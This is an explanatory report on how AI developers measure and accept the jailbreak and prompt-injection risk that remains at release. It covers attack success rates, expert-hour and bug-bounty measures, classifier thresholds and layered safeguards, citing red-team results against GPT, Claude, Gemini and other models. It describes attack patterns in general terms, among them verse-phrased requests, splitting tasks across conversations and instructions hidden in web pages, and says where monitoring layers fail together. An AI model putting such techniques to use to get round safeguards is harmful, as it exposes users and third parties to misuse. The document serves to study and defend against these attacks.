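# How AI developers escalate and accept known adversarial risks before a release

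## What residual adversarial risk is and why it reaches a release decision

Residual adversarial risk is the risk that remains when a developer releases an AI model that people can still attack successfully. Developers of general-purpose models train them to refuse dangerous requests and add filters and monitoring. Before a release, testers try to defeat these protections, and they often succeed. The developer can then fix the weakness, restrict who may use the model, postpone the launch, or release the model knowing that some attacks still work.

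OpenAI faced that choice with GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, attacked the model's protections against misuse for hacking in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs in response. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, AISI got through in every round, often within hours. Some of its attacks let the model carry out long tasks in areas such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block these attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI still released the model to the public, with safeguards that it said would "sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

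### The basic terms

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards to obtain behaviour the developer meant to block. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to break into a computer network but answer when the user asks the same question in verse. Researchers in Italy similarly used poetic language to trick 31 AI systems, according to *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a New York Times report in The Star.

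A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of blocked requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new trick for each one. AISI's red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) found one for GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it drew out prohibited content on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. In a post on its own filters, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ranks universal jailbreaks as the top threat because they carry the greatest risk of real-world harm.

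In a prompt injection, an attacker, usually a third party, hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model acts on them against its user. For example, a person asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page contains invisible text with instructions to send the person's files to a stranger. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an assessment with advisers from 30 countries, uses the term more broadly for inputs "designed to circumvent safeguards", which include jailbreaks. Anyone comparing published figures therefore has to check which meaning applies.

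A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse less likely or less harmful. Examples include training a model to refuse harmful requests, checking users' identities, and banning accounts. Another is a safety classifier, a separate automated system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it flags as harmful.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. For GPT-5.6, it includes the possibility that a criminal finds an attack similar to AISI's and uses it before OpenAI notices. The size of that risk depends on what an attack unlocks, and a working jailbreak may unlock very little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out a rough scale. Anthropic deliberately tunes its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A minor jailbreak unlocks only these requests, or goes slightly beyond them into ambiguous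 ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks an entire class of them.

People disagree about where a given attack falls on such a scale, and even about whether it counts. Shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. By the end of the month, Anthropic had classified all the reported jailbreaks of the model as minor. Because the company was judging its own product, a reviewer would want to see what the attack produced before accepting that label.

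Risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by someone with authority, to proceed with a stated residual risk. For example, an executive might sign a note approving a launch even though testers expect more jailbreaks that get the model to help with hacking, on condition that monitoring is running and a team is ready to respond to new reports. The record shows what the company knew and who was accountable for the decision. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that some companies have begun to formalise their acceptance criteria, but they found no established mechanism for validating a developer's acceptance decision before a release.

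### How an attacker differs from an ordinary error

Every model makes mistakes in ordinary use, and developers can estimate how often. To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and counted the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. For harassment, the estimate was about 8.6 violations per 100,000 turns. This is a sensible way to predict what ordinary users will encounter, but it has little bearing on what AISI found in the same model, because ordinary users were not trying to make it fail.

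Attackers look for the cases where a safeguard fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts therefore has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand attempts, which software can easily make. Real attackers also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because they learn from each refusal. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which covers 7,826 harmful requests, found that both models withstood most automated attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request now rarely worked, and most successful attacks adapted as they went.

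An attacker who finds a failure can repeat it, so a failure that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring becomes much more likely on the next attempt. The attacker can also share the method with people who lack the skill to discover it themselves. Unlike ordinary errors, which are scattered over many users and subjects, failures from a shared jailbreak are concentrated where somebody wants them.

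Average scores hide how often attackers succeed when they can try repeatedly. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about 50% when they have ten tries. If those tries were independent, safeguards would fail on only about 7% of them, which would look respectable in a table of averages.

A red-team result shows that safeguards can be bypassed, but not how many people would find the bypass or do damage with it, so reading it as a forecast of harm would be a mistake. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards, it had access that no outside attacker has. It could read the monitoring system's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and it saw the classifiers' verdicts in real time.

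### Why developers do not expect to remove every weakness

OpenAI and Anthropic both doubt that more work before launch would remove every vulnerability. OpenAI calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models" and thinks some universal ones will likely exist for any model. Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. It compares models to software, where no program is immune to vulnerabilities, but adds that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

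Bengio and colleagues, who had full discretion over the content of their 2026 assessment, conclude that attackers consistently develop new attacks that work on the most advanced models and that progress on worst-case robustness has been slow. Companies say much the same, though those that want to release a model have an obvious interest in doing so.

Part of the reason is how developers make models resistant. In adversarial training, they construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly. This requires concrete examples of failure, so it protects best against attacks that somebody has already thought of. Attackers can rephrase a request in endless ways, and a model that has learned to refuse one version may comply with another. Bengio and colleagues call this a "cat and mouse" game, in which developers update their models after each discovery and adversaries look for the next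 one. Some researchers hope to prove mathematically that a model meets given safety conditions, but such proofs so far assume that test conditions match real use, and nobody can yet scale them to large models.

Better training would also not change the fact that the same answer can be used for good or harm. An account of the weak points in a country's response to biological threats can help an official repair them or a terrorist exploit them, and the two requests may be identical. A developer could prevent more harmful uses by blocking far more requests, but this would also block more legitimate ones.

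This is an observation about current models and methods, not a proof, and attack success rates have been falling. In the meantime, the two companies aim to make attacks difficult. OpenAI wants an attacker to need "considerable time and effort" to discover a universal jailbreak. AISI's few hours are hard to reconcile with that aim. Its privileged access explains some of the speed, and an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer, but a determined group can work for much longer than a few hours.

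### Defence in depth

No single safeguard stops every attack, so developers combine several, and one can stop what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. Harm gets through only when all the safeguards miss the same attack. Bengio and colleagues compare the approach to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops an infectious disease alone.

OpenAI describes several layers of safeguards for GPT-5.6 that act at different stages. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests. In the two larger models, detectors monitor patterns in the model's internal computation as it writes. If an answer seems about to turn harmful, the system pauses it until a separate check is complete. A fast classifier also sends conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or hacking to a slower reasoning model, which can block the response. Automated systems look for suspicious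 patterns in an account's behaviour across conversations, which may lead to a human review or a ban. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive capabilities for vetted users.

Three layers that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss one in a thousand if they failed independently. Attackers undermine that independence by looking for a prompt that defeats all the layers at once. OpenAI tries to make the failures more independent by training the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers. How well this works has to be tested, and AISI's universal jailbreaks suggest that, for hacking, the layers acting within a conversation can still fail together.

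OpenAI also argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, so an attacker who completes one still faces barriers at the others. This is plausible for biology, where much of the work happens in a laboratory and suppliers can control the materials. It is weaker for hacking, since nearly every step happens on a computer and some of AISI's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks. Account reviews and bans may still catch an attacker who needs many conversations.

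Most of these layers depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters are public, can run it without the outer layers and can more easily remove the safety training. The developer cannot recall the model afterwards, so the release decision is much harder to correct.

### What a reviewer may have to judge

The most definite kind of residual adversarial risk is a known working exploit, an attack that testers can rerun on demand. Reviewers can ask whether it reproduces, what it gives an attacker and whether a fix works. For instance, the strongest attack from OpenAI's automated search succeeded on 10% of test tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added protections. Researchers also find exploits after launch. A report from Amazon researchers on Fable 5 led to US export controls and a suspension of the model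 in June 2026.

A known class of weakness with no fix is harder to deal with. Testers understand the general pattern and can block individual examples, but new ones keep appearing. One such pattern is to split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations, so that a filter checking one question at a time doesn't detect the harm. Prompt injection is another example, because an assistant has to read other people's web pages and messages to be useful. Postponing a launch helps little when no fix is expected, but the company can still limit the damage by giving the model fewer permissions, admitting fewer users, or monitoring across conversations.

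Sometimes reviewers can only suspect that undiscovered attacks exist. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but said it expected people to find jailbreaks of varying severity. The value of such a report depends on the quality of the search. Bengio and colleagues warn that a failure to identify risks does not show that the risks are low, particularly when testers had little access or time. Even a large search can miss a lot. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and brought in four private testing firms for over a month, but AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round.

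Patching known exploits can leave a class of weakness in place. OpenAI blocked the attacks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected similar ones. A reviewer who counted only the open findings would have missed the remaining weakness.

Companies take several steps between the discovery of a weakness and the release decision, though they name and order these steps differently. Testers measure how often and how easily the attack works. Engineers estimate how many harmless requests a fix would block, how much it would slow answers, and how much it would cost. Someone then rates the severity of the remaining risk and documents it for reviewers. After they examine the evidence, a person with authority accepts the risk or refuses the release. A new attack or a challenge from outside the company can reopen the decision after launch.

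## How developers measure the attacks that still succeed

Developers can count how many attacks get past a model's safeguards, time how long a skilled person needs to get past them, or pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. They also give government institutes early access for their own tests. These methods produce numbers in different units, and the same model can look strong on one and weak on another, so a reviewer has to know what each number measures.

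### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the attacker gets what they want. Testers calculate it per attempt, counting every try separately, or per task, counting the tasks in which at least one try succeeded.

Suppose testers try to hijack an email assistant during 100 tasks, such as summarising a message or booking a meeting, and make ten attempts on each. If 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the per-attempt rate is 2%. The per-task rate is 20% if those successes fall on 20 different tasks, but 2% if they all fall on two tasks where every attempt succeeds. Engineers could switch off two broken features before launch, but a weakness that appears in a fifth of the assistant's tasks would be much harder to deal with.

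Reviewers who have only a per-attempt success rate p can estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^k, assuming the attempts are independent. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 18%.

Real results can fall well below this curve. The security firm Gray Swan tested an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, with strong prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The gap is probably there because some targets are much easier than others, so the easy ones break early while the hard ones keep resisting. When difficulty varies like this, putting the average rate into the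 formula overestimates the success of repeated attempts. The lower rates still offer developers little reassurance, because an attacker who can choose a target will choose an easy one.

Tests can also understate the risk, because attackers learn from their failures. Many tests run the same prepared attacks against each new model. This makes models easy to compare, but a prepared attack stays the same after a refusal, whereas a person would try something else. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes a test of 15 models from five companies by researchers at Cisco, which sells security products. They sent about 30,000 single prompts and held 1,456 longer conversations, in which the attacker rephrased refused requests, adopted personas or split the task into pieces. GPT-5.4's attack success rate rose from 2.7% on single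 prompts to 24.7% in conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 3.6% to 16.2%. Three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversations, with Nova Micro's rate falling from 64.9% to 30.9%. A reviewer therefore can't use a fixed factor to convert one kind of score into the other.

Developers have begun to automate adaptive attacks. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to send an attack, watch the response and try again. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of scenarios outside GPT-Red's training, while human red-teamers succeeded in only a small share of the same scenarios. Human testing alone would have badly underestimated how many of those scenarios an attacker could break.

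OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its production models, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that the model would resist attackers whose methods OpenAI has not trained against.

### When no attack succeeds

When testers report no successes, the success rate is probably below some limit that depends on the number of attempts, but it may not be zero.

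If the true success rate is p, n attempts will all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians set this probability to 5% and solve for p to find the 95% upper bound, which is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no successes. For small p, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

After 300 failed attempts, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is 3/300, or 1%. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass such a test about one time in 20, so testers can't confidently rule out that rate. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 5%, testers would need about 5,800 failed attempts in a row.

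PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic measured a 1% attack success rate for an attacker that combined several known techniques and adapted as it went. The article calls this "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

The bound also applies to test scenarios. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reported no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios on the model's browser agent, which operates a web browser for the user. If those scenarios were a random sample of those the agent will encounter, up to about 2.3% of all scenarios could still be vulnerable to the same attacks. Running more attempts on the same 129 scenarios would measure the risk in those scenarios more precisely, but it wouldn't show how the agent handles websites unlike the ones tested.

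Randomness matters even more for the attacks than for the scenarios, because the bound covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, and a creative attacker does not choose attacks that way. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for example, describes a test in which the research nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or hacking. It found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

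If the 1,500 attacks count as a single sample, the upper bound on the success rate of attacks of this kind is 0.2% for the two models that passed. Yet AISI had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of its own testing. The results are compatible because AISI's experts had privileged access and developed attacks for that system, whereas FAR.AI recombined tricks that anyone can look up. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor, and passing it shows only that a model resists publicly known methods.

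FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,200 for the two models for which it found none. The last figure is less certain because 1,500 failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of one in 500. If costs rise in proportion to the number of attacks, the average cost of a success could be as low as about $4,700, which is still far more than for the other two models.

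### Current prompt-injection scores

Success rates are particularly useful for prompt injection because a single success can be enough to do harm. Some of the most detailed published figures are in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which separates results by product, number of attempts and safeguards, as VentureBeat reported. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without those safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that quoted only the coding result would be reporting accurately but would omit that attackers could hijack the model quite easily in another product.

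Safeguards made a much larger difference in Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. VentureBeat reports that when the model reasoned before acting, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. A company building its own agent on the model without equivalent protection should plan around the 31.5% rate, while customers who use the protected browser product face a rate closer to 0.5%.

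Comparing developers is harder because they run different tests. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a robustness score (higher is better) that covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI calls the model "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. A reviewer would need the rates behind that description before using it.

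Gray Swan's benchmark for prompt injections hidden in outside material allows a more direct comparison. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results Anthropic published with Opus 5 in July. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with up to 15. They succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time with up to 15 attempts. If OpenAI's figure of 0.05% per attempt had carried over to this test, at least one of 15 independent attempts would have succeeded less than 1% of the time. The two tests use different kinds of injection, and OpenAI had trained the model against the attacker in its own test. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

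Gray Swan has since begun to publish results independently of the developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan funds these public tests itself and controls the conclusions. Gray Swan also develops safety benchmarks with Nvidia, though Nvidia's last place doesn't suggest favourable treatment.

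| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, safeguards off | 1 | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
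| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, safeguards on | 1 | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The best of these scores are much lower than those of a year earlier, but software can make far more than 15 attempts. An attacker can plant instructions on thousands of pages at almost no cost, and a popular assistant may read many of them every day. The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 kept rising between ten and 100 attempts, so the rate at 15 may not be the highest an attacker can reach.

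### Why universal jailbreaks became the main concern

A single answer is much less useful to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Anthropic used this observation to decide what to measure when it introduced stronger protections, called ASL-3, in 2025. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concerns models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

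Anthropic started from a threat model, a description of who might attack and what they would need. After consulting outside experts, it concluded that the most worrying projects take weeks or months. A non-expert would get stuck repeatedly and need substantial guidance, asking dozens of questions along the way. If a jailbreak worked for only one question, they would have to find a new one at every step. A universal jailbreak would remove that obstacle, provided the model's answers remained accurate and detailed. Anthropic therefore made "highly effective universal jailbreaks" its main concern, especially those that anyone could find with an internet search.

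At the time, such jailbreaks were widely available for most models. Anthropic did not think it could calculate the probability of a catastrophe, so it adopted a largely qualitative standard, under which it would identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It didn't interpret its policy as requiring safeguards that always work.

These measurements are useful only if the threat model is right. Anthropic acknowledged that a non-expert might get a useful plan in a short exchange and carry it out without further help. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis and said that its protection against them was lower. If short exchanges turn out to be enough, a reviewer would need to know how often the model answers any single dangerous question, rather than how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak.

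### Expert hours

Testers can measure how long it takes to find a reusable jailbreak. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked participants to get past an earlier version of its classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. A grading system checked each answer for specific details. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four obtained answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50.

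The number of hours an attack takes is easier to interpret than a success rate because it suggests who would have time to carry out the attack. But an average from four people is imprecise, and it excludes everyone who gave up. For attackers, the shortest time matters more than the average, since only one person needs to find a jailbreak and publish it. The shortest time tends to fall as more people try.

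Participants in the challenge could see when an answer had passed, and on the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. In a real attack, a novice working alone would have no grader and might not recognise a wrong answer. But participants also had no reason to improve an answer after it passed, so their results may understate what the same jailbreaks could produce. Anthropic says answers from an unguarded model were consistently more detailed than jailbroken ones, but on one of the eight questions the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, at 4.8 against 4.4.

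Anthropic tested more directly whether a jailbreak was useful. It asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology to plan how to obtain a virus, and experts graded the plans. Eight people could use only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better. This suggests that the jailbreak made the model's answers much worse. With eight people in each group, however, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that every jailbreak has the same effect.

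The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes universal jailbreaks for every system the institute had tested. The jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

AISI did find that some safeguards had improved. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the older system and more than seven hours to break the newer one, which AISI describes as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort. The expert used a publicly known technique on the older system but had to invent one for the newer system, so most of the increase may have come from blocking a known technique. That is progress, because far more people can copy a technique than devise one. The increase is less useful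 for estimating how long the newer system would resist someone who already had a good idea.

Progress was also uneven. Basic jailbreaks still worked on some systems released at about the same time, and AISI usually found it much easier to break safeguards outside biology. Developers also can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

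The figures of 33 hours for Anthropic's classifiers and seven hours for the system AISI tested are barely comparable, because the people, questions and pass marks were all different. Expert hours are most useful as a measure when the same team attacks successive versions of one system under the same conditions.

Figures from government testers, who have no product to sell, also have limits. AISI cautions that its compliance measure doesn't capture whether the information a model gives is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

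### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, a developer pays outsiders who report weaknesses. The bounty can continue after launch, when a red-team exercise has normally ended. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of its ASL-3 classifiers, with more for those that worked more widely and produced better answers.

The programme and other red-teaming found several methods that extracted information of concern. In most cases the answers were much worse than those of an unguarded model, though this varied, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all the methods. These reports are proof that the weaknesses existed, but counting them doesn't show how many remain, because the number of reports depends on how many people looked and how hard. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowd-sourced study that found more than 60,000 successful attacks, but the success rate can't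 be calculated without the number of attempts.

A bounty that draws few reports is just as ambiguous. The safeguards may be strong, or skilled people may have found the payment too low or sold their discoveries elsewhere. Anthropic planned to monitor the number of active participants and look for black markets in jailbreaks, which would help distinguish these explanations.

A bounty can also help show how quickly a developer fixes a vulnerability. Using about 16,000 red-team prompts, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of the earlier attacks and tested it on the later ones. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but more harmless questions were blocked. This test is more realistic than one that uses attacks the classifier has already seen, though attackers in the later half had not been trying to defeat the improved version. Anthropic could retrain a classifier in less than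 an hour and evaluate it in another hour or two, but deploying it sometimes took days.

Anthropic considered how hard universal jailbreaks are to find and how quickly it could fix them, and expected highly effective, publicly known ones to be available on no more than 10–20% of days. This estimate was a judgement, and its upper end would still allow more than 70 days a year. An advantage of the estimate is that the company could compare it with what happened after launch.

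### What a reviewer needs to know about a result

Developers keep changing a system until launch, so the version they test may differ from the one they release. Anthropic's figure of 33 hours came from an earlier classifier than the one it released. The released classifier was smaller, and Anthropic had set it to block fewer harmless requests, so the company warned that it might be less robust. The same issue arose in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards equally robust. They may be if the new classifiers distinguish harmful requests more accurately, but a reviewer should ask for attack results from the new version.

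A test report should also list which safeguards and settings were active. On its own set of jailbreaks for hacking, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal is only one layer of OpenAI's protection, so the remaining 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would get through the whole system. Ordinary product settings can also change the result. In Cisco's tests, switching on reasoning cut the attack success rate in conversations with Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco's researchers found no public benchmark or model card that reported this kind of difference between settings.

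To judge attacker effort, a reviewer needs to know how many hours the attackers worked, how skilled they were, how many attempts they made, whether they could adapt, and whether they could see the safeguards' decisions. Without these details, the reviewer can't tell whether "no universal jailbreak found" describes an afternoon spent trying a list of old attacks or a month of expert work.

Finally, the result needs an error margin based on the number of independent examples. Before launching its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic ran 10,000 test examples and blocked 99.7% of them. All 10,000 were made by applying known jailbreak techniques to just 25 biology questions, so they were not independent, and an error margin that treated them as independent would be far too narrow.

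In a usable record, developers might report that three experts spent 120 hours attacking the release version with every classifier running and without seeing the classifiers' decisions. They might add that the experts found a universal jailbreak after 45 hours, and that it worked on 18 of 20 test requests, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 68% to 99%. The record might also include that engineers patched the jailbreak two days before the review and that nobody has yet attacked the patched version.

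## What stronger safeguards cost in usefulness, speed and money

When testers find an attack that works, engineers can often stop it by making the safeguards stricter. This usually blocks more harmless requests too, and it may slow the model or make it more expensive to run. Someone at the company has to decide how much of these drawbacks to accept, and that choice determines how much risk remains for reviewers to consider.

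### Choosing a threshold

A safety classifier typically scores each request or answer by how harmful it looks, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. If engineers lower the threshold, the classifier misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones, because the scores of the two groups overlap. For example, a toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question, and a threshold that blocks the poisoner will also block the toxicologist.

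In an invented example, a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. Setting A of its classifier blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, or about 10,000 a day, and catches 95 of the harmful ones. Setting B blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, or about 50,000 a day, and catches 99 harmful ones. Switching from A to B therefore stops four more harmful requests a day but wrongly blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones, or about 10,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. B is the better choice only if missing one harmful request is worse than wrongly blocking about 10,000 harmless ones.

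The average under A is much lower, at about 105 false positives for each harmful request caught. A manager who looked only at that average would badly underestimate how many false positives come with catching the last four. Harmful requests are so rare that nearly all blocked requests are harmless under either setting. About one in 100 blocked requests is harmful under A and about one in 500 under B, so a company that banned every user it blocked would mostly ban innocent people.

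Whether catching one more harmful request is worth 10,000 false positives depends on what the answer would let someone do. It could easily be worth it to withhold a missing step in making a biological weapon, but clearly not to block an offensive joke. The number of missed requests is also only a rough guide to harm. A blocked attacker can rephrase and try again, so stopping four more requests may not stop a single attack. But an attacker who needs dozens of answers may give up after enough refusals, even if some requests get through.

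People have to decide how many harmless requests a safeguard may refuse. Anthropic's researchers made that choice explicit when they developed a set of classifiers against chemical weapons, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). They first set limits on false positives. For instance, the classifiers could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the share of harmless requests refused in a public collection of longer chatbot conversations, and no more than five points on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. The researchers then tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

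### The earlier trade-off in image recognition

Researchers had already found a similar trade-off in image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Training classifiers on such pictures, known as adversarial training, made them harder to fool but often less accurate on unaltered pictures.

In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues built a simplified mathematical case in which protecting a classifier from attack unavoidably lowers its accuracy on ordinary data. The classifier can use one strong clue that is right 95% of the time, or many weak clues that are almost always right when taken together. Small changes to the input don't affect the strong clue, but they can reverse all the weak ones. A classifier that relies on the weak clues is nearly perfect on ordinary data but fails under attack. To withstand the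 attack, it has to ignore them and use only the strong clue, which makes it wrong 5% of the time.

In the same year, Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, a training method that lets developers adjust the trade-off. It minimises ordinary error + β × instability, where instability measures how much the classifier's output changes when an attacker slightly alters the input. Raising β usually makes the classifier more robust, but it also makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

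These results apply only partly to language models, because they concern tiny changes that leave the correct label the same, whereas a jailbreak can rewrite a request completely. The side effects may also differ, since a language model trained on many attacks may start to refuse harmless requests that resemble them. Developers can avoid some of this by adding a separate classifier outside the model, which leaves the model's own abilities intact. However, the classifier also blocks some harmless requests and requires extra computing.

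Some developers deliberately limit what their models can do. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training. That presumably makes a jailbroken version less useful to hackers, but it also makes the model less useful to people who defend networks.

### What Constitutional Classifiers cost

Some of the best published measurements of these costs come from Anthropic's work on classifiers. Sharma and colleagues started with a constitution, a written list of what the model may and may not help with. It permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. They had a language model generate examples of permitted and prohibited content, added translations and known jailbreak styles, and trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it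 partway, so users don't have to wait for the whole answer to be checked.

Participants in a bug bounty spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to break the first version of the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. But that version was impractical because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then wrote more detailed rules about harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model.

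Anthropic tested the updated version of its classifiers with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers increased refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

The rise in refusals was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research. It amounted to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The updated version also covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to rules that included biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. A developer that wants its safeguards to cover more subjects should therefore expect to block more harmless requests.

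Combining the 3,000 hours of failed attacks with the 0.38-point rise in refusals would be a mistake because they come from different versions of the safeguard. In the public challenge that Anthropic ran afterwards, a two-person team found a universal jailbreak.

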